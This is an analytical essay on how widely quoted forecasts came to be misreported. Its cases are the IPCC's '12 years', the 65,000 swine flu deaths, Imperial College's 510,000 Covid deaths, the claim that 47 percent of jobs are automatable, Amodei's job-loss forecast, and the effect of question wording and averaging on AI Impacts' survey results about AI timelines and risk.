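In a special report published in October 2018, the IPCC concluded that the world would likely reach 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the current rate. The world had already warmed by about 1 degree and was warming by about 0.2 degrees per decade, so the remaining half a degree would take about 25 years, until the early 2040s. The range reflects uncertainty about both the warming so far and its rate.

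The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace the number to the early end of the IPCC's range, which ran from 12 to 34 years after 2018. The IPCC report also contains a better source for a 2030 date. In its scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030. On that reading, 2030 is a milestone for governments that want to meet a particular target, not a date after which action is useless.

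People who repeated "12 years" left out the upper end of the IPCC's range, 34 years, and the condition that warming would continue at the same rate. The IPCC had estimated when the temperature would pass a threshold, but they often spoke of catastrophe or the end of the world. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that her generation was looking at a world that would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said that she hadn't meant it literally.

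One of Asayama and colleagues' objections to the deadline was that it could encourage governments to move it instead of cutting emissions. Governments could let the temperature overshoot 1.5 degrees and promise to bring it back down, or they could reflect sunlight to hold the temperature steady while carbon dioxide built up. Asayama and colleagues compared this to borrowing. Psychologists have found that people who are short of something tend to borrow too much of it, and a government that is short of time may do the same. To repay the debt, someone would later have to remove the extra carbon dioxide from the air.

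They also worried about what would happen once 2030 had passed. Most damage from climate change is gradual or intermittent, so people who had expected a sudden catastrophe might conclude that scientists had raised a false alarm. A countdown could lead governments to judge policies only by whether they met the deadline, and to neglect fairness. Talk of an emergency could help someone justify authoritarian measures. And the message might only reach people who were already worried, while putting off others whose support is needed for a lasting climate policy.

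The case for deadlines is that they get people to act. Asayama and colleagues conceded that neither a global temperature nor a carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit within a given warming limit) sounds urgent to most people, whereas everybody understands running out of time. They linked the 12-year headlines to the school strikes, the proposed Green New Deal in the United States, Extinction Rebellion's protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. If those movements led to lower emissions, a misquoted number may have done more good than an accurate one would have. But it's hard to know how much the number contributed, since the school strikes began before the IPCC's report. The harms are just as uncertain, because *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* is a short commentary that predicts what a deadline could do but doesn't test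 its predictions.

A few scientists tried to correct the number. Myles Allen, who helped write the 2018 report, warned protesters against it in an article for The Conversation in April 2019. Asayama and colleagues called on the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly, and complained that the silence of the IPCC and most climate scientists made them appear to agree with it. The IPCC had a reason to stay out of the argument, since its authority depends partly on neutrality about policy. In 2021 it revised its central estimate for reaching 1.5 degrees to the early 2030s, about ten years earlier than the middle of the old range. The 2030 date was therefore closer to the IPCC's later view than its critics could have known. The original headline was still not a faithful quotation, and the revised estimate was still for when warming would reach 1.5 degrees, not for when a catastrophe would occur.

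### 65,000 deaths from swine flu

A new strain of influenza, which became known as swine flu, reached Britain in April 2009. On 16 July the British government published figures to help hospitals and local authorities prepare. Up to 30 percent of the population might fall ill, and between 0.1 and 0.35 percent of those might die. For a population of about 62 million, the upper limits give

$$62 \text{ million} \times 30\% \times 0.35\% \approx 65{,}000 \text{ deaths}.$$

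With the lower fatality rate, the same calculation gives about 19,000 deaths. The government adopted that figure as its upper limit in September, when it had better data, and on 22 October it cut its planning figure to 1,000 further deaths. By 18 March 2010, 457 people in the UK were known to have died.

The 65,000 figure was a "reasonable worst case", a British planning term for the worst outcome that officials think it sensible to prepare for. They calculate it by multiplying together a pessimistic value for each quantity, so the result is much less likely than any one of those values. If the illness rate and the fatality rate each had a 10 percent chance of reaching their upper limits, and the two were independent, there would be only a 1 percent chance of both doing so. Planners knew this. An influenza planning text published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) combines an illness rate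 of 50 percent with a fatality rate of 2.5 percent, which gives 750,000 deaths. It warns that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that such an outcome is relatively unlikely, but still recommends the number for national planning. It also notes that the scenario ignores any government response.

The estimate for swine flu was so high because doctors at first mostly saw people who were ill enough to seek help. Many others had mild infections or no symptoms, so nobody knew how many cases to divide the deaths by. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* points out that no sensible estimate of the fatality rate was possible without tests showing how far the infection had spread, and that these weren't available until September 2009, after the first wave.

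Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, wrote the official review of the pandemic, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*. Hine (2010) found that England's chief medical officer had taken great care to tell journalists that the figures were for planning and weren't predictions. Some reported this properly, but others did not, and people got the impression that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. Hine thought the wording was partly to blame, since "reasonable worst case" sounds like something that could easily happen.

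Her more important criticism was that ministers and officials never publicly used the government modellers' forecasts of the second wave, which were made after the first wave had passed and were very accurate. The worst case was the only public figure on how the pandemic might develop, and it didn't match the mild illness and few deaths people could see. Hine thought this could have damaged trust in the government. She recommended publishing best estimates regularly, partly because a single figure is less newsworthy when new ones come out every week. She also asked the health departments to reconsider the term "reasonable worst case".

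The figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths was an upper limit for planners, but it came to be treated as a government forecast, and headlines left out the lower values in the range. The government replaced it with a far lower number within 14 weeks, but the misreading persisted. The Independent, in *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*, reported that the warnings had "proved far too pessimistic", as though somebody had predicted 65,000 deaths. In 2020 a graphic on social media listed the figure among Neil Ferguson's failed predictions because it was based on his modelling.

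The misreading may have hurt the government's reputation, but there is little sign that the figure led to excessive spending. The government signed contracts for 132 million doses of vaccine on 26 June, three days before it asked its scientists for the revised planning figures. The figure did help with planning, as intended. In August every region of England and Wales had plans that could cope with up to 65,000 deaths. Hine judged the overall response "proportionate and effective".

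### Imperial College's 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020 Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on Covid-19. Links Medicus, in *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020), quotes the report's best-known sentence, which predicts about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in an unmitigated epidemic", meaning one in which governments took no measures against the virus. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, adds that the model assumed people wouldn't change their behaviour voluntarily, because nobody had a validated way to model this.

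The size of the number follows from two estimates. If 80 percent of 66 million people caught the virus and 1 percent of them died, there would be

$$66 \text{ million} \times 80\% \times 1\% \approx 530{,}000 \text{ deaths}.$$

Ferguson discussed the fatality rate on BBC radio on 12 February. He recalls that he avoided stating the total because he was afraid of sounding alarmist, and that the interviewer worked it out on air.

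The report also examined two government responses: mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it, and suppression, which would use much stricter measures so that each infected person infected fewer than one other on average. In a press release quoted by Truth or Fiction (2020), Ferguson said that mitigation might halve deaths but would not keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. The team projected far fewer deaths under suppression.

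Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a lockdown on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with strict measures in place, the UK was unlikely to have more than 20,000 deaths. Several American news outlets treated this as a retraction, and The Federalist reported that he had "walked back" his predictions. At a White House briefing on 26 March, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the American response, said that the British number had gone from half a million to 20,000 and that her team was trying to understand the adjustment. Ferguson replied on Twitter the same day that his estimate of how deadly the virus was had not changed, and that without the new controls he would still expect up to about 500,000 deaths.

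The forecast of 510,000 deaths assumed no measures and the forecast of 20,000 assumed strict ones, so both could have been right. People cited the lower forecast as proof that the original warning was exaggerated, but it proved too optimistic within weeks. By 4 May the UK's death toll was 28,374, according to Costa News. Ferguson attributes the error to his team's suppression scenarios, which had the measures starting earlier in the epidemic than they actually did.

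Nobody can check the 510,000 in the same way, because Britain didn't leave the virus alone. Later studies estimated that about 1 percent of people infected in the first British wave died, which supports one of the two main assumptions. Bulgaria, which had lifted most of its restrictions by the autumn of 2020, offers a rough comparison. According to Ferguson's statement, its excess deaths equalled about 0.25 percent of the population in November and December, and another 0.2 percent in the spring. The same share of Great Britain's population would be about 290,000 people in five months. This makes several hundred thousand British deaths plausible, although the two countries differ in age, health and hospital care.

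Another Imperial study, which NIHR Imperial BRC summarised in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), estimated that the measures had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by 4 May. It is weak support for the 510,000 figure because it also compares reality with a model in which nobody reacts to the epidemic, whereas people do react when those around them start dying. A paper by Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley allowed for this and for overwhelmed hospitals, and estimated between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. The single figure of 510,000 therefore left out a lot of uncertainty, even when quoted with its condition.

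The 500,000 figure came to be quoted without its condition, and many people tried to restore it. Ferguson himself replied, and that November The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) rated the graphic about his record false, because 500,000 was a projection for a country that took no action. The Telegraph, which opposed lockdowns, made 15 corrections to articles that criticised Imperial's modelling after the university pointed out errors. These efforts corrected the published record but did less to change the argument. The Ferret was still correcting the claim eight months after Ferguson first did, and similar versions had appeared in The Spectator and National Review.

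Both supporters and critics of the lockdown have credited the 510,000 figure with causing it, which Ferguson disputes. In his statement, he says that government advisers had been looking at similar projections since early March, and that the government had in effect chosen suppression the day before his report came out. In his account, the turning point was a meeting on 13 March, when he asked health service representatives whether it could cope with the patients expected under mitigation and they said no. He has an interest in how people remember these events, but the projections he describes are in the advisers' published papers. The figure may have helped explain the decision to the public more than it helped cause it.

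The term "reasonable worst case" returned in 2020, when officials may have mistaken a forecast for a worst case, the reverse of the public's mistake in 2009. Ferguson's team thought a fatality rate of about 1 percent was likely, but the government's scientific advisers compromised and adopted it as the reasonable worst case. In his *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he argues that officials regard a worst case as unlikely almost by definition, so the label may have contributed to the slow response. Ferguson would prefer the government to prepare for several scenarios and narrow them down as data comes in.

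### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that a forecast that assumes nobody acts can look like a false alarm when people do act. The AI Futures Project's dates make this assumption, so if AI development slowed, its forecasters could be accused of a false alarm, as Ferguson was. If a forecaster later gave a lower number that assumed a new policy, people would probably mistake that for a retraction too. Stating the condition clearly isn't enough to prevent this, since Imperial stated its condition in the same sentence as its number.

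The event that a number refers to can change in an AI forecast as easily as it did with "12 years", as in Inc.'s article about Kokotajlo. Officials who plan for AI risks also need to say whether a number is what they expect or the worst case they want to prepare for, since people have mistaken each for the other.

Climate and pandemic figures are easier to correct than AI forecasts, so the comparison is weaker here. Climate scientists can test a model against the physics of heat and gases, a century and a half of temperature records, and evidence from past climates. Epidemiologists had counts of deaths within days and measurements of infection within months, which is how the British government could cut its figure from 65,000 to 1,000 so quickly. There is some evidence for checking forecasts of AGI, because AI systems' abilities can be measured and the predicted years arrive. There is almost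 none for checking a probability of human extinction, because there is no agreed model of how it would happen and no equivalent of Bulgaria, where a different policy showed what Britain might have avoided.

No body with the IPCC's standing reassesses the central numbers about AI every few years, either. The IPCC took a long time to narrow its range for climate sensitivity, but it had a procedure for doing so, and the evidence eventually became strong enough to require it. An estimated 10 percent chance of extinction could bring together people who mean different things by it, as the climate range did, with no one in a position to revise it.

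## The claim that 47 percent of jobs are at risk, 2013 to 2026

The best-known number about AI and employment soon drew critics and rival estimates, but it too had no official body to revise it. In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at the University of Oxford, released *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne 2013). They estimated that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk" from computerisation, their word for automation by computer-controlled equipment. The figure was an estimate of the share of people working in occupations that machines could take over entirely, but many readers took it as a prediction that nearly half of American jobs would disappear within 20 years.

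### From 70 labels to 47 percent

The estimate began at an Oxford workshop, where Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the task descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants were among the 37 labelled 1, while surgeons, lawyers and plumbers were labelled 0.

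To score the other 632 occupations, they needed features that all 702 had in common. They thought three kinds of work would be hardest to automate: handling objects in cluttered or awkward places, creative work, and work that depends on social skill. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent these, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases, then learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It gave each occupation a number $f$, which was higher the more the occupation resembled those labelled 1, and converted it into a probability:

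$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

An $f$ of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent and an $f$ of 2 gives 88 percent. The classifier defaulted to 50 percent for any occupation very unlike the 70 examples, so a score near 50 percent can mean that the examples provided little information about that occupation.

Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was at least 70 percent. They then added up the number of people who worked in such occupations in 2010 and divided by the total:

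$$\text{share at high risk} = \frac{\text{jobs in occupations with } P \geq 0.7}{\text{jobs in all 702 occupations}} = 47\%$$

The 702 occupations had about 138 million jobs, so 47 percent is about 65 million. Another 19 percent of jobs were at medium risk, with scores between 30 and 70 percent, and 33 percent were at low risk.

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given a random pair of occupations, one labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the classifier scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time. The experts' labels were therefore largely predictable from the nine ratings. But the check compared the classifier with the experts' opinions, not with jobs that machines had actually taken over, so it couldn't show that the labels were right.

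Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, questioned the labels in *Behind the headline number* (2019). They pointed out that accountants and auditors interview staff, advise managers and design record-keeping systems, which makes it hard to see why the experts thought machines could do the whole job. Frey and Osborne also didn't explain how they combined the experts' opinions. Their scores tended to be higher for occupations that need more manual dexterity, although they had described dexterity as an obstacle to automation.

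### The cut-off and whole occupations

Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk using other cut-offs. With their employment data, the share at the original cut-off is 48 percent instead of 47.

| Score needed for "high risk" | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 17% |

Frey and Osborne could have reported anything from 17 to 64 percent by moving the cut-off, without changing any labels. The cut-off also makes a small difference in score matter a great deal. Maids and housekeeping cleaners, who held about 888,000 jobs in 2009 according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, scored 69 percent, so none of those jobs counted toward the 47 percent. If they had scored 71 percent, all of those jobs would have counted.

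One way to avoid a cut-off is to count each job in proportion to its score, so a job with a score of 80 percent counts as 0.8 of a job. Coelli and Borland's figures give a total of at least 52 percent by this method. So although the 70 percent cut-off is arbitrary, it didn't necessarily exaggerate the result.

Counting whole occupations matters as much. Once an occupation passed the cut-off, every job in it was classified as at risk, although two people with the same job title may do quite different work. Technology also often takes over part of a job and leaves the worker with more time for the rest. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their estimate didn't capture this.

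### The rival estimates of 9 and 14 percent

In 2016 and 2017 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn scored individual workers instead of occupations. They took an international survey in which people describe what they do at work, estimated how the answers related to Frey and Osborne's scores, and used that relationship to score each worker. An accountant who spends most of the day with clients could score lower than one who checks ledgers. Arntz and her colleagues concluded that only 9 percent of American jobs were at risk.

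A 2018 study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also used the survey of individual workers. It put 14 percent of jobs across OECD member countries at high risk, from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. Aoki and colleagues later used 14 and 47 percent as the two figures in their anchoring experiment.

Osborne and Frey (2018) replied to both studies in *Automation and the future of work*. They objected that the 9 percent study also used workers' sex, education and income to predict their risk, which implied that a female taxi driver with a doctorate was safer from self-driving cars than a man who had been driving for decades. The OECD study avoided this mistake, but they thought it had no evidence that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain a drop from 47 to 14 percent. Its simpler model was also worse at predicting labels it hadn't been trained on. They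 also argued that even when workers' tasks vary, employers can simplify them to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted tractors.

Coelli and Borland criticized the 47 percent estimate, but they also partly agreed with criticism of the 9 percent estimate. They thought most of the gap between the two arose because the survey behind the 9 percent sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which blurs differences between occupations. Such coarse data pulls risk scores toward the middle and leaves few above 70 percent. This may explain the 9 percent better than the claim it is often cited to prove, that counting whole occupations exaggerates the risk.

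The OECD's results are just as sensitive to the cut-off. Another 32 percent of jobs in its study had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, so a cut-off of 50 percent would have raised its headline number from 14 to 46 percent. All three estimates, 9, 14 and 47 percent, also depend on the same 70 labels. If the Oxford workshop was wrong about accountants, that error could affect all three, and a minister who treated them as independent measurements and settled on a number in between could repeat it.

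### "Perhaps a decade or two"

Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They said that number would also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, none of which they had modelled. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so they left out any new ones that technology might create. In their 2018 reply they wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction," and added that they had given no timeline.

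The original paper is less clear about this. It describes the high-risk occupations as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which suggests a timeframe while calling it unspecified. In the next sentence, it suggests reading the probabilities as a "rough timeline", on which high-scoring occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". The reply quoted the disclaimer at length but neither of these passages.

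The method does not support a timeline, because the experts answered a yes-or-no question about existing technology, which gave the classifier no data on when jobs would be automated. Frey and Osborne noticed that the scores clustered near 0 and 100 percent and took this to mean that automation might come in two waves with a pause between them. Coelli and Borland thought the clusters much more likely resulted from the type of model and the nearly even split of the labels.

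Other writers then removed the remaining doubt about the date. Coelli and Borland's own abstract puts 47 percent of jobs at high risk "in the next 10 to 20 years". The labour economist Michael Handel made a bigger change in a 2022 article for BLS. He first described the jobs as "at risk of automation between 2010 and 2030", which is fairly close to the original. But he later wrote as though Frey and Osborne had forecast that total employment would fall by 47 percent in two decades. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* also describes the study as a projection of job losses, and identifies it as the main source of widespread fear of automation.

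Some of the most widely read versions of the error come from critics who thought the number was too high. ITIF's *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017), from a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, called the study "just plain wrong" and complained that virtually every article on the subject cited it. Critics have a reason to prefer the stronger version, because a forecast of mass unemployment is easier to refute than an estimate of what machines could do. But repeating that version keeps the number in circulation without its context.

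People also misread the scores for individual occupations. Handel's slides, *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks on a claim that the United States would go from a million grounds and maintenance workers to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. Brooks objected that no robots were doing this work. The claim seems to come from treating a score of 95 percent as the share of workers who would lose their jobs, when it was the probability that the occupation belonged in the automatable group.

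### One set of scores in many official reports

The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* documents the study's influence on governments. British universities submit case studies like this to a national assessment that helps decide their funding, so Oxford had a reason to make the influence look large, but the case study cites the reports and speeches it relies on.

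In the United States, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the scores to hourly wages and concluded that the country needed better training and education. In Britain, a 2017 review of working practices commissioned by Prime Minister Theresa May cited the study. Osborne also gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. In 2015, the BBC turned the scores into a web page where people could look up their occupation, and it had 1.3 million views on its first day.

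Other institutions used the scores to produce new headline numbers. In 2015 the Bank of England's chief economist told a trade union audience that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones could be at risk. The American figure is well above Frey and Osborne's 65 million. Counting each job in proportion to its score would give a higher total. The World Bank estimated that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were at risk, although it noted that low wages and slow adoption of technology would soften the effect. The International Labour Organization, in a report that Handel lists among the study's replications and uses, estimated that 56 percent of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries were "at high risk of displacement due to technology over the next decade or two".

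Coelli and Borland list further studies that applied the scores to Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore, Germany, Japan and South Africa. These studies add information about how many people work in each occupation in each country, but their judgments about whether a machine can do the work all come from the American scores, and so from one workshop. Because each study reports a different number, a reader could easily miss the common source and take them for independent findings that agree with each other.

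The number's effect on policy is harder to establish. Handel mentions calls for a universal basic income as a response to mass idleness, which make sense if half of all jobs are about to vanish. But the policies in Oxford's case study are mostly training, education and help for workers who change jobs. Governments recommend these in most decades, and would probably have done so if the figure had been 14 percent. Oxford claims that the study shaped policy, but the documents show only that officials cited it.

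### Tests against employment

American employment grew by 16 million jobs after 2013, according to ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss from AI Didn't Happen* (2022). The number of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest risk scores, grew by 16.4 percent between 2013 and 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9 percent. Across all occupations, higher scores went with slightly worse job growth. The correlation was 0.26 in magnitude, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth.

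Coelli and Borland designed a fairer test. They accepted that Frey and Osborne had estimated only what technology could do, and asked whether the scores helped explain which of 701 occupations grew faster between 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exact scores explained employment growth better than the high-risk label did. Employment in an occupation with a score of 100 percent would have grown about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a score of 0.

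That relationship largely disappeared when Coelli and Borland added categories for routine and non-routine work. The gap fell from 6.6 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Economists already knew that computers had for decades been replacing routine work that follows fixed rules, such as filing and data entry. The scores did help identify which jobs were growing slowly, but governments could have learned the same from the older theory. Some individual scores were poor guides to employment. Personal care aides were rated at high risk, yet their number nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

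Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, compared the claim that nearly half of jobs might go between 2010 and 2030 with actual employment from 2010 to 2023. He did the same for BLS's ten-year projections of employment in each occupation, which assume that new technology spreads gradually. The data strongly supported the BLS projections. In earlier slides, Handel estimated that high-risk occupations' share of all jobs would likely fall by 2 to 4 percentage points over the whole 20 years.

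The 2022 BLS article shows that large job losses within an occupation are unusual. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, the occupations that shrank that fast held only 9 percent of American jobs. The article also covers 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as vulnerable. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than employment as a whole, although the number of telemarketers halved.

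The most recent test is more favorable to the scores, but it is weak evidence. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares employment in 70 occupations in 2019 and 2024. On average, high-risk occupations shrank by 3 percent and medium-risk ones by 6 percent, while low-risk ones grew by 8 percent. These averages cover 36, 18 and 16 occupations respectively, and give each occupation equal weight regardless of its size. Employment of models, one of the high-risk occupations, rose by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk average would be about minus 6 percent, the same as for medium risk. The period also includes the pandemic, and the 70 occupations aren't a representative sample, because they come from lists of the jobs to which Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was most and least applicable in 2024.

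Frey and Osborne can object that all of these tests check a forecast they didn't make. They would be right about ITIF's headline and Handel's comparison with a loss of half of all jobs. A machine may be able to do a job for decades before employers find it worth buying, and a growing economy can create work faster than machines take it over. In their reply, Osborne and Frey pointed out that more than 40 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. Someone who had called those jobs automatable in 1900 would have been right, even if total employment had grown every year since.

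This defence helps Frey and Osborne less against Coelli and Borland, who asked only that the scores contain some useful information about employment. It also leaves the estimate with no date and no claim about actual job losses, which gives a government little idea of what to prepare for or when. Yet Oxford's case study credits the paper with providing "quantitative, actionable information to policymakers". Readers made the date much firmer but didn't invent it, since Frey and Osborne had written "relatively soon" and "perhaps a decade or two".

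On the dated reading, the forecast's two decades run until 2033, and AI has become much more capable since most of these tests. But the jobs that now look exposed are often different from those the forecast put at risk. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to resist automation, and gave writers, editors and mathematicians scores of about 4 to 6 percent. All three are among the occupations for which Copilot was most applicable. Broady and colleagues conclude that AI has since narrowed or removed many of the obstacles to automation on which the scores relied. If half of all jobs turn out to be automatable by 2033, the 47 percent figure will look accurate, but many of the scores behind it will still have been wrong.

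### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose estimates of catastrophic risk are also widely quoted, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Unlike Frey and Osborne, he was talking about actual job losses and gave a time frame. But he published no list of occupations and no model, so critics have nothing like Frey and Osborne's 70 labels to examine. He also said only that these outcomes "could" happen, which is compatible with almost any probability.

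The ranges soon disappeared. Writers who doubt the forecast help to spread it, as they did with the claim that 47 percent of jobs are at risk. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) describes Amodei as arguing that AI could eliminate the jobs "within five years" and push unemployment "as high as 20 percent". It also cites Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI and automation could cost the United States nearly 100 million jobs in a decade, including those of 47 percent of truck drivers, and presents both as dire predictions that the evidence contradicts. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* opens with chief executives' predictions of white-collar "bloodbaths", then examines the labour market since the release of ChatGPT.

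Most of the data these debates rely on cover all workers. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Australia's employment department, DEWR, found no broad upheaval either, but between November 2022 and February 2026 employment grew more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations (5.6 percent) than in the least exposed fifth (9.5 percent). Neither finding is strong evidence about entry-level jobs, because young people starting out are a small part of the workforce and companies can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone.

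The findings in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) come closer to Amodei's claim. Payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 also showed no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19 percent figure compares two groups of young workers and is not the share of entry-level jobs that AI has eliminated. Still, this is the pattern one would expect early on if Amodei were right about who would be affected, and the gap has been widening.

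ITIF called the job losses a myth in June 2026, 13 months into Amodei's forecast, which covers up to five years. If unemployment is still low in May 2030, Amodei can reply, as Frey and Osborne did, that he only described what AI could do.

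## How survey wording and averaging produced the headline AI forecasts, 2016 to 2026

Amodei spoke only for himself, but several of the best-known AI forecasts come from surveys of hundreds or thousands of researchers. The most widely quoted are by AI Impacts, the research group that also ran the informal poll about arguments for AI risk. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has asked researchers almost the same questions since 2016. Depending on how the question is worded and how the organisers combine the answers, the 2023 survey alone could support 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 as the year by which machines are as likely as not to outdo people at everything. It could also support either 5 or 10 percent as the typical researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome.

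### Three surveys and a median that stayed at 5 percent

For the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted everyone they could who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on the same two conferences. For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal.

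| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that all occupations are automatable | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ*, a reply to critics, still described the results as "coming soon".

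The last two rows come from a question about the long-run effects of machines that beat people at every task. Participants assumed such machines would exist and divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome did not change, which makes opinion look more stable than it was. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of researchers who thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50 percent likely rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. This raised the mean but not the median, which depends only on the middle responses.

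AI Impacts also had to explain that "median 5%" meant the researcher in the middle of the group gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, not that 5 percent of researchers expected one. In the 2022 survey, 48 percent of participants put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and 25 percent put it at zero.

### Dates that move with the question

Grace and her colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told participants to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than people. The survey's 2047 forecast is therefore for a different event than most forecasts of AGI.

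The organisers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the question about dates. In the fixed-probabilities version, participants gave the number of years until the chance of such machines existing reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that such machines would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions ask for three points on the same curve of probability over time, so someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the 50 percent question in the first version and "50 percent" to the 20-year question in the second.

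In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years group after 34, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight, so it depends on the organisers' decision to use both versions as well as on what researchers believe. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a similar framing effect in a 2019 survey, where the fixed-probabilities version produced timelines 57 percent shorter.

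Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts. The numbers in the questions may act as anchors, since one group reads "40 years" before answering and the other reads no dates, but the surveys can't confirm this. The framing effect doesn't explain why the forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts used both versions in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

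Answers differed even more when the organisers asked about occupations instead of tasks. They defined "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 participants gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that were better at every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap had been 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

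Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, but they suggested several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before the question about all occupations, participants estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about one difficult job may have made full automation seem further away. Some participants may also have pictured companies actually replacing their workers, although the question told them not to.

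"AI researchers expect machines to beat people at everything by 2047" and "AI researchers don't expect full automation until the 2110s" are both fair summaries of the same survey. The 2022 survey first became known for its earlier date, 2059 (later recalculated as 2060). AI Impacts announced that date before it had analysed the answers about occupations, and warned that it was probably earlier than an overall estimate from the survey would be. The answers about occupations gave a date of 2164.

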